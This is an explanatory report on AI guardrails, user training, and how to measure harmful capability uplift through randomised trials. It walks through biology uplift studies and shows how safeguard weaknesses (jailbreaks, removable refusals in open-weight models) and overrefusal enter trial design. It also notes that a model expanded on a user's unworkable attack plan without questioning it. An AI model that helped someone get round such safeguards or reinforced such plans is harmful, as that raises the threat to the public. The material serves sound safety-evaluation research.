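# Do AI guardrails and user training reduce harmful capability uplift, and how can this be measured?

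## What are AI guardrails and user training supposed to prevent?

Harmful capability uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model, beyond what they could already do with ordinary tools such as search engines, textbooks and standard software. AI developers try to limit it with guardrails, also called safeguards, which are technical measures on the AI system itself. Schools, employers and governments also provide user training, or upskilling, which teaches people to use AI well or to recognise AI-made deception. Guardrails and training both aim to reduce harm, but they affect different people at different times, and some training may increase harm.

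The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) described steep growth in misuse incidents, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery.

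### Uplift is more than dangerous text

A man who speaks no Danish and wants to defraud Danish pensioners by email can use a search engine and a free translation tool to produce one stiff, generic letter in an afternoon. With a chatbot, he can produce fifty fluent letters in the same time, each mentioning the recipient's town or bank. The uplift is the difference between what he can do with the chatbot and what he can do without it. A fluent Danish copywriter who got the same fifty letters from the same chatbot would gain much less, so uplift depends on the person and the available alternatives as well as the model.

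Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that most safety testing does not measure uplift. In red-teaming, for example, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. They usually stop once the harmful text appears, and rarely check what a motivated person could have managed with a web search. A model that recites a page from a public chemistry textbook produces alarming text but possibly no uplift.

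A model can also make someone more dangerous without writing anything alarming, by explaining basics and helping the person past early mistakes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift" only for cases where AI improves a novice's practical skills enough to carry out a complex technical task competently. In a trial of AI-assisted cyberattack exercises, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found the strongest gains for novices on the opening questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, some mixture of foundational skills and motivation to carry on. Someone checking the transcripts for forbidden content might well miss that kind of help.

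### Where each guardrail acts

The earliest place to intervene is the training data, where developers use automated filters to remove documents on subjects such as weapons development. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry account of current practice, describes two limits. Much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps vaccine researchers, and a model may develop a dangerous capability from harmless material. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

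After the main training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of requests it should decline and rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Jailbreaks are possible because the model keeps its knowledge and only learns to withhold it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails should block. Refusal training can also go too far and make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

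Classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers during the conversation and flag or block those that look dangerous. Some check an answer while the main model is still generating it. The developer has to choose how strict to make them. A stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests that the guardrail blocks or downgrades.

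When a classifier flags something, the company running the model can block the answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, alert the police. It can also fall back to a weaker model, which answers instead. Blocking limits the user to the help available from other tools, while the weaker model may still provide some uplift of its own.

Account monitoring tracks a user's behavior across many conversations. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that a user who consistently produces suspicious content is more likely to be misusing the model than someone who triggers a filter once, so companies can investigate or restrict such accounts with fewer mistakes. By the time a company acts, though, the user may already have received some of the help they wanted. A ban may also cause displacement, where the user moves to another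 model or tool. Bengio and colleagues add that some misuse is difficult to detect, and that enforcement can hinder useful safety research.

Access restrictions apply before anyone types a request, by limiting some capabilities to vetted users. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, verified medical researchers get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for vaccine work, while everyone else uses the guarded version. This requires identity checks, which raise privacy concerns.

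Most of the measures on this list depend on a company controlling access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify. The effects of data filtering and refusal training are built into those files, but the other measures apply only if whoever runs the model chooses to add them. Users can also undo the refusals with further training. Casper and Mindermann consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies to fix weak safeguards.

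European regulators expect developers to use many of the same measures. The EU AI Act's code of practice has measures for signatories that include filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Who receives the training

"Training reduces harm" is not a claim anyone can test until it specifies who receives the training.

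Vaccaro and colleagues list familiarity or training with a model, better tools and repeated practice among the factors most likely to amplify harmful capability. Training matters because of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model scores alone and what a person using it scores. A beginner may ask a vague question, accept a wrong answer and give up. Someone who has learned to divide up a task, supply context and check the replies gets more out of the same model, and these skills are as useful for fraud as for legitimate work. A public course in using chatbots therefore also teaches them to the few people who enrol and mean harm.

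A course in the underlying subject, by contrast, raises what a person can do both with and without AI, so the measured uplift could shrink while the person becomes more dangerous.

Ordinary users don't intend harm, but they can cause or suffer it by accident. For example, one person might follow bad medical advice from a chatbot, and another might install AI-written code with a security hole on an employer's website. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, which excludes accidents and incompetent use. In *Our Research Agenda*, the British government's AI Security Institute includes widespread overreliance on AI and unreliable outputs among the risks it plans to track. Training for ordinary users is usually called AI literacy. The OECD's *Designing safe AI systems for education* (2026) describes this as young people's capacity to engage with AI, create with it, question it and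 manage it with critical thinking.

The remaining group is the people targeted by AI-aided attacks and those who defend them, such as a pensioner who opens a fraudulent email, a voter who sees a faked video, or a technician who patches a server. A research project described in Stanford's *Open Question* asks how people can judge whether AI-generated information is trustworthy and how they can avoid AI-powered deception, so it covers both kinds of protective training.

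After the pensioners are trained, the fraudster still writes the same letters at the same speed, but fewer people reply. Uplift studies typically compare what people can produce or complete with AI and without it, and by that measure his ability has not changed. His ability to cause harm has arguably fallen, though, since fraud needs a victim.

The groups overlap. Security staff who study how attackers use AI also learn something about attacking, and an ordinary office course may teach both prompting and scepticism. Such a course could protect most of its students and still make one of them more capable of harm.

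### From model output to harm

Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse Chain. A person needs certain capabilities, only some of which come from AI. The person then carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. When judging guardrails and training, it helps to split the beginning of this chain into what the model outputs and what the person does with that output.

In the Danish example, the chatbot writes the letters, but the fraudster still has to find addresses, an account to send from and a bank account that will accept the money. The pensioner also has to believe the letter. Afterwards, the bank may refund the loss and the police may catch the fraudster.

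| Link | What can act there | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Filtered training data, trained refusals, classifiers, fallback to a weaker model, vetted access | Refusal rates, success of jailbreaks |
| Person's action | Account bans, controls on non-AI inputs such as email accounts or chemicals; training would-be attackers also acts here, in the wrong direction | How many people complete a task with AI and without it |
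| Harm | Training of targets and defenders, spam filters, labels on AI-made content | Quiz scores beforehand, responses to simulated attacks, actual losses |
| Response | Refunds, prosecution, changes to rules | Money recovered, repeat offences |

Bans appear at the second link because they usually follow some use of the model, although they work by cutting off later output. Accidents involve fewer steps. The user acts on a bad answer and damage results, so AI literacy for ordinary users takes effect when they act on an answer.

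Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain of events leading to harm, because more of the facts are known by then. A question about how to break into a network might come from a thief or a security professional, and the developer often lacks the context to know which. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, supports their view. A phishing email can look very much like a marketing email, so a guardrail strict enough to stop phishing would also interfere with marketing, and much of the protection has to come from email screening and alert recipients.

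They reach the opposite conclusion about chemical weapons. They think restrictions on AI capabilities are warranted, alongside controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis services, because there are too many possible targets to defend, the harm is severe, and little can be done to reduce it afterwards. Training and guardrails are therefore poor substitutes for each other, since media literacy can't protect a person from a toxin.

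The balance has shifted somewhat toward late measures since that paper appeared in 2023. Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and the public for failures and misuse, a separate fourth pillar of their 2026 research agenda. They did so because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

### Refusal rates, quiz scores and actual harm

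Refusal rates are easy to measure, and developers and governments use them widely. The AI Security Institute built one such test with other parts of the British government. Its staff collected questions seeking technical help with crime, some plainly harmful and some with innocent uses, and reworded them to make a larger set. They gave these to a range of models and had another language model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The Institute says the tests so far cover only text, measure only compliance and allow only a single exchange.

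A large share of substantial replies suggests weak refusal training, but it does not show that anyone could embezzle more successfully with the model than with a web search. The Institute plans further studies that compare people using AI with people using only the internet.

A model's refusal rate and the uplift it provides can also vary independently. A model trained on filtered data might answer every question, but badly, so that it never refuses and provides very little uplift. Another model might refuse every blunt request and still teach the background skills that a novice lacks. A 90% refusal rate for some kind of request does not mean 90% less harm, because users can keep trying. If each refusal were independent, a user who sent ten such requests would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are not independent, so the true figure could be well above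 or below that.

Quiz scores have a similar weakness because they mostly measure whether people know about a deception, and resisting one under pressure is a different skill. The OECD has built AI literacy into its next PISA assessment, the international test of 15-year-olds, to track how students' preparedness differs by country, social background, gender and age. That is a sensible use of a test, but it cannot show what the same students will do years later when a scammer using a cloned voice phones them to ask for money.

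Counting victims shows whether training works only if the count is compared with what it would have been without training. Suppose AI lets fraudsters send ten times as many letters, and training halves the share of recipients who fall for one. The number of victims still rises fivefold, so anyone looking only at the total would conclude that the training had failed. Without the training, however, the number would have risen tenfold. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most such resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

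Researchers stay near the start of the chain because they cannot ethically ask volunteers to defraud pensioners or build a weapon, and because real-world harm has many causes at once. Instead, they usually use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one, and have some participants attempt it with AI and others without.

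## How is harmful capability uplift measured, and how much is there without guardrails?

The uplift a study finds depends heavily on what people without AI are allowed to use, how researchers score the task, and how they calculate uplift from the scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions. In the first, participants work without AI but keep search engines, documentation and their other usual tools, because a baseline without any tools would exaggerate the uplift. In the second, participants use AI through the same interface as real users. In the third, the AI system attempts the task alone, which shows whether the people contribute anything. If a model writes a nearly complete solution at the first request, the participants are only passing it on, and their skill matters much less than a comparison of the two human groups would suggest.

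### The uplift ratio and its limits

The main measure in this framework is the uplift ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which compares people using the model with whichever did better alone, the people or the model. Suppose that people score 30 out of 100 unaided, the model scores 70, and people using the model score 60. U is then 2 because the model doubled their score, but S is about 0.86 because they still scored lower than the model alone. U matters more for safety, but a low S suggests an elicitation gap, meaning that better-trained users might get more from the same model.

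If nobody can do the task without AI and somebody can with it, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues set U to infinity in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This is sound, because giving someone a new ability is a bigger change than making a capable person faster. In a small trial, though, a zero can easily occur by chance. If 5% of people could do a task unaided, a control group of ten would contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the AI group would then count as infinite uplift.

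The same model can produce a much larger ratio, U, on a harder test. On a test marked out of 100, U can be at most 2 if the control group averages 50, but it can reach 10 if the control group averages 10. It therefore seems too optimistic to argue, as Vaccaro and colleagues do, that the ratio allows comparison across tasks and studies because it has no units.

A ratio also leaves out how many people succeed. The invented figures below compare a very hard task with a moderate one. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it.

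| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Difference | Odds ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 5 | 4 |
| Moderate task | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points | 9 | 400 |

The model looks far more dangerous on the very hard task when judged by the uplift ratio, but it produces a hundred times as many extra successes on the moderate one. Reading the odds ratio of 9 as "nine times as likely to succeed" would greatly overstate the model's effect. Which measure matters most depends on the harm, since four extra mass-casualty attacks could matter more than 400 extra convincing scam emails. If a study publishes the raw success rates, readers can calculate all three measures.

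Vaccaro and colleagues want to reverse the usual statistical priorities of behavioral science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Under their proposal, researchers would choose the smallest uplift that would worry them, for example U = 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a trial found no significant difference, they would then check whether the data rule out an uplift of that size. Few published studies come close to this standard. Four of the nine entries in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public evaluations have no sample size.

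### Whether a safe task predicts a dangerous one

A proxy task is useful only if uplift on it predicts uplift on the dangerous task. Better statistics cannot establish whether it does, because researchers cannot run the dangerous task to compare.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way around this. Researchers would describe every task with a set of numbers (18 in their example) for features such as its complexity, the expertise and materials it needs, and how easily others could detect it. Tasks with similar numbers count as close. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks they can safely run, to find out how close two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. If uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other well in closely matched pairs, researchers have some reason to trust a proxy that is just as close to the dangerous task.

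Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example uses a protocol for making a harmless protein as a proxy for a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. It gives a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. These figures are illustrative, because they assumed the two parameters that convert similarity into probability. With those parameters, even a pair of tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. They also give two different thresholds for a valid proxy. In the main text, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in the other task (an R² above 0.25). In the appendix, they recommend a correlation of at least 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation.

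They acknowledge that the method still needs testing. For now, the choice of proxy depends on expert judgement, and readers have to consider what each proxy leaves out.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Trials on models with their guardrails off measure the most uplift that guardrails could remove, at least for the people, model and task tested. If people do 1.4 times as well with an unguarded model as without it, a perfect guardrail brings that ratio back to 1.0. If they do no better with the model, the guardrail has no uplift to remove, however many requests it blocks. More skilled users or a stronger model would raise the maximum uplift.

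*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

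All participants took a four-hour course on using AI, which covered prompting and how to deal with false answers. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but not AI tools, which the researchers blocked. Because both groups took the course, the trial measures the effect of AI access among people with a little training, not the effect of the training.

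The models ran without safety classifiers but still had their refusal training, so they may have declined some requests. The maximum uplift could therefore be somewhat higher than this trial suggests.

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the proxy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm each one came from.

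The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but the groups differed by only one success, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. On this outcome alone, AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

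Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The individual tasks are more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five. The gap was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The same result can be reported as a ratio of 1.25, a difference of 13.5 percentage points, or an odds ratio of about 1.8, so the choice of measure affects how large the uplift appears. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% with AI compared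 with 62.5% without. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner.

Because the data were sparse, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. A modest benefit therefore seems most likely, though there may be none. The fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect looks very unlikely for these novices and these models.

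The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 intermediate steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. These comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. In a separate model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

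This progress matters if an attacker has more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, though the trial ended too soon to test this. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the separate tasks into one continuous process.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which is mainly useful as a warning about small samples. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, five using OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five using the internet alone. The paper does not report that any guardrails were turned off, but such a benign task would probably have triggered few of them.

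On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, a ratio of 1.33. When the laboratory tested the samples for the protein, it found the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group, a ratio of 1.5. Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the final totals partly reflect that help.

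The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy, because a study can't detect much uplift when most people succeed without AI. Active Site had the opposite problem: so few people finished in either arm that the main comparison was nearly uninformative. The Los Alamos team doubts that formal significance testing suits this kind of study, and recommends observing in detail how people use the model and where they go wrong. This advice is hard to reconcile with Vaccaro and colleagues' call for large, high-powered trials. Observation can explain why AI helped or failed, but it doesn't measure how much uplift a guardrail would have to remove.

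### Anthropic's trials of planning

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a long series of uplift results for models without guardrails, mostly on written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies, and only Anthropic had such a trial.

In that trial, contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

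Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists the ratios. Anthropic first reported a statistically significant uplift of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its next round, in May 2025, it reported 2.5 for the stronger Claude Opus 4, which was also significant, and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. The same round tested Sonnet 3.7 again and found a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant. Since the result for a single model can change this much between trials, small differences between models mean very little. The review also lists two other Anthropic studies from 2025, with eight and ten people per group, that found no significant effect.

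Anthropic then ran a harder test, in which PhD-level scientists had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Deloitte designed the scoring, which checks for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The table combines results from the system cards (safety reports released with new models) for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

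| Model | People with the model | Internet-only group | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Uplift ratio for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | not stated | 9.6 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | not stated | not stated | 8.4 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 4.3 | not stated |
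| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 6 | 4.0 | not applicable |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results it would treat as an important signal: an uplift ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. The ratio was 1.97, just short of the threshold. But participants had four days in this trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time also raised the control group's score. Calculated from the published figures, the control group's average score was about 0.34 out of 1 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. Compared with the earlier control group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of about 2.4. Anthropic was right to use the control group that had the same amount of time, but a small change in the control group's score can move a result across a threshold.

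Five months later, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the November threshold, but by then Anthropic had tightened it to fewer than 1.8. The stricter threshold is defensible because a protocol with even one critical failure would probably not work, and Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the threshold. Even so, the results are much weaker evidence when the threshold changes between models.

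The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete one, and the best had two critical failures. The model working alone did about as well as the PhD biologists who used it, so the synergy ratio was probably close to 1, meaning that their expertise added little to what the model could already write on this task.

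Anthropic also ran a more open-ended trial with Mythos Preview, in which ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They also found cases where the model elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. The trial had no comparison group working without AI, so "highly uplifted" was the experts' impression, not a measured difference.

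Much of the later evidence has the same limitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes five teams that each combined a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. Self-ratings are weak evidence of uplift. In the Active Site trial, people using AI came to think it was helping them less between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

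A chemical trial in the same system card did have a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three working without it. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no ratio, and with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad plan could change the result.

The most striking result for Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three teams led by plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That implies the teams worked about 36 times as fast with AI, but the speedup depends on the graders' guess. When Anthropic repeated the exercise later in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly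 better than the generalists.

Anthropic has become more worried about its models over this period. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but could not yet replace most kinds of world-class expertise. It treats its recent models as able to give significant help to people with only basic technical training, though it admits that this is hard to establish. Unguarded models probably provide more uplift in 2026 than in 2025 because they are more capable. Outsiders have less evidence for judging how much, because the published evidence has shifted from ratios against a control group toward expert opinion.

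### Why plans improve more than laboratory work

Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4 gave uplift ratios of 2.5 for attack plans and 1.82 for virology protocols. It was also one of the models available to the novices at Active Site, where the pooled estimate was 1.42. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates could overlap, and planning tasks do not always show uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 0.94 and 1.15 for the 2024 planning studies by RAND and OpenAI. Still, there are good reasons to expect a gap between uplift on planning tasks and uplift in the Active Site study.

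Some of the apparent conflict between the results for written plans and for laboratory work comes from how they were scored. A written protocol earns points for every correct element, so a better draft scores higher even if it would fail in practice. The main outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial gave no credit for partial success. If Anthropic had scored its Mythos Preview trial the same way, counting only people who wrote a protocol free of critical failures, the result with the model would have been zero out of 12. If Active Site had reported only intermediate steps, its main finding would have been that AI helped at nearly every stage.

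The rest has more to do with the work itself. A plan is text, and a language model can write most of it, as Mythos Preview did in runs without human help. Growing cells takes a steady hand, clean technique and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both arms at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. At Los Alamos, an earlier version of the AI system, which could see and speak, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

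Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where they make the experiment fail, than in a written plan, where a grader may miss them or deduct a few points. The models at Active Site gave usable step-by-step help with cell culture but often made mistakes in the DNA work. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

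The participants also differed. Anthropic's virology trials used PhD-level scientists, who can recognise some bad answers and ask better follow-up questions. Active Site's novices often could not, and those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues think their four-hour course may have been too short to teach people to get expert-level help from a model. If so, their trial underestimates what a better-trained novice could do.

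The length of a trial probably matters too, because AI saves the most time at the start, when a person is working out what to do. A two-day trial may therefore measure an advantage that would shrink over two months. The Los Alamos ratio fell after a second attempt, which fits this explanation, but with ten people the drop could easily be chance.

Better plans can still be harmful. A skilled team with a working laboratory may lack the knowledge that a model can supply, so the planning results could be more relevant to such a team. The laboratory results are a better guide for a novice working alone, and Anthropic cautions that even experts would find it difficult to carry out a protocol with a perfect score.

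## How can a trial isolate the effect of a guardrail or a training course?

Most human uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, 15 of which were randomised trials with at least these two groups. This comparison shows how much a model helps people. To show how much of that help a guardrail prevents, or how much a training course adds, a trial must also vary the guardrail or the course between groups.

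### Why two groups are not enough

If volunteers with a guarded model do no better at a task than volunteers with only a search engine, the guardrail may have blocked useful help. But the model may not have been able to help even without the guardrail, the task may have been too hard for anyone, or the volunteers may have used the model badly. A trial with only these two groups can't separate these explanations, and only the first is a reason to trust the guardrail.

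Anthropic's planning trials of unguarded models do not measure how much of the uplift a guardrail would remove. Vaccaro and colleagues call for studies that compare safety measures, but their three basic conditions do not vary the guardrail.

The simplest way to isolate a guardrail's effect is to add an arm whose members use the same model with its guardrails off. In the invented example below, 5% of people complete a hard task without AI, 10% with the guarded model, and 17% with the unguarded model.

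| Comparison | Success rates (invented) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model and no AI | 17% and 5% | The uplift a guardrail could remove: 12 points, or a ratio of 3.4 |
| Unguarded model and guarded model | 17% and 10% | The effect of the guardrail: 7 points |
| Guarded model and no AI | 10% and 5% | The residual uplift, which remains with the guardrails on: 5 points, or a ratio of 2.0 |

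The share of uplift removed is the effect of the guardrail divided by the uplift it could have removed:

share of uplift removed = (unguarded − guarded) / (unguarded − no AI) = (17 − 10) / (17 − 5) = 7/12, or about 58%

A company could accurately report from these results that its guardrail removed 58% of the uplift or cut successes by 41%, and a critic could use the same results to show that the guarded model still doubles a person's chance of success. Readers need all three success rates to see that these claims are consistent.

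The share is not useful if the unguarded model provides no measurable uplift. In the Active Site laboratory trial, slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it, so the denominator would have been negative.

Researchers also have to decide which protections to turn off, because most commercial models have several layers. If a trial compares the fully guarded model with a version that has only the classifiers turned off, as Active Site's did, it measures only what the classifiers add. To measure all the layers together, researchers need a version that the developer never trained to refuse.

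The two groups should differ only in whether they get the guardrail or the training course. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends identical interfaces and warns against combining AI access with other changes, such as extra training. For a guardrail trial, this means giving the guarded and unguarded groups the same model version, time limit and website. Otherwise, a difference in their results might come from a website that is harder to use rather than from the guardrail.

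Some volunteers with the guarded model will probably give up after a few refusals. Discouraging people is one of the ways a guardrail works, so excluding these volunteers because they barely used the model would leave the most persistent people in the guarded group and make the guardrail look weaker than it is. Kelly and colleagues recommend that the main analysis count everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did afterwards.

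### Crossing guardrails with training

Measuring the effect of a training course requires a separate comparison. Volunteers stand in for would-be attackers, and the course teaches them to use a model well. Researchers have to decide at random which volunteers take it, because people who choose to take a course in AI differ from people who don't.

In a factorial design, researchers randomly assign each volunteer to either the guarded or the unguarded model and, separately, to either the course or no course. That makes four groups, and a fifth group works without AI. This design can test whether trained users get around guardrails more easily than beginners, which separate trials of the guardrail and the course would miss.

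The table extends the invented example. The success rate without AI is still 5%.

| | Guarded model | Unguarded model | Effect of the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 10% | 17% | 7 points lower |
| Course | 18% | 22% | 4 points lower |
| Effect of the course | 8 points higher | 5 points higher | |

The guardrail lowers success by 7 points among untrained people and by 4 points among trained people. The 3-point difference between those effects is the interaction. In this example, the guardrail removes 58% of the uplift for untrained people but only 24% for trained people (4 of 17 points). A developer who tested the guardrail only on untrained volunteers would greatly overestimate how well it works against trained people.

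Whether a trial finds an interaction between the guardrail and the training can depend on the measure. Suppose the trained volunteers had instead succeeded 34% of the time with the unguarded model and 20% with the guarded one. The guardrail would then cut successes by 41% in both the trained and untrained groups, which suggests no interaction. But it would lower the success rate by 14 percentage points among trained people and 7 among untrained people, which suggests that it works better on trained people. It would also remove 48% of the uplift among trained people and 58% among untrained people, which suggests that it works worse on trained people. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

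Many courses also teach the subject itself. A course on using AI for laboratory work might explain some biology, for example, which would help people even without a model. Suppose this teaching would raise success without AI from 5% to 9%. If researchers compared trained users of the unguarded model (22%) with untrained people who had no AI (5%), they would attribute 17 percentage points to the model. The correct figure is 13, because the comparison group should be people who had the same biology teaching but no AI (9%).

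One solution is to teach everyone the subject, including the group without AI, and vary only the lessons on using AI. Another is to add a sixth group that takes the whole course but works without AI. This costs more, but it also shows whether the course makes people more capable without AI, which an uplift ratio can hide. People who don't take the course should probably spend the same amount of time on an unrelated one, so that extra attention from teachers does not explain the result.

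Paskov and colleagues report that some researchers give all participants introductory training, as Active Site did, to even out differences in skill. Others first measure participants' experience with AI, then randomise separately within each level of experience. This second approach would suit a crossed design better because researchers can still vary who takes the course.

The length of the course limits what we can conclude from a trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Even if a half-day course has no effect in a trial, six months of practice could still have a large one.

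A similar design would work for protective training. Researchers could have letter writers produce simulated scam letters with a guarded model, an unguarded model or no AI, then send them to consenting recipients, some of whom had taken a course in spotting fraud. They could compare response rates to measure the effects of the guardrail and the course, and test the interaction between the two to see whether the course still protected people from the most convincing letters.

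### How many people the trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and z₂ on the power they want. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Detecting the difference between 17% with the unguarded model and 10% with the guarded model takes about 370 people per group. At 95% power, the trial needs 613 per group.

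Showing that the unguarded model provides uplift is much easier because the difference, 17% versus 5%, is larger. A trial with 103 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference but only about a 31% chance of detecting the guardrail's effect.

Even with 370 people per group, the estimated share of uplift that the guardrail removes would be very uncertain. If the results were exactly 5%, 10% and 17%, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from roughly 23% to 89%. The interval is wide because the share is the guardrail's estimated effect divided by the estimated uplift it could have removed, so it combines the errors in both estimates.

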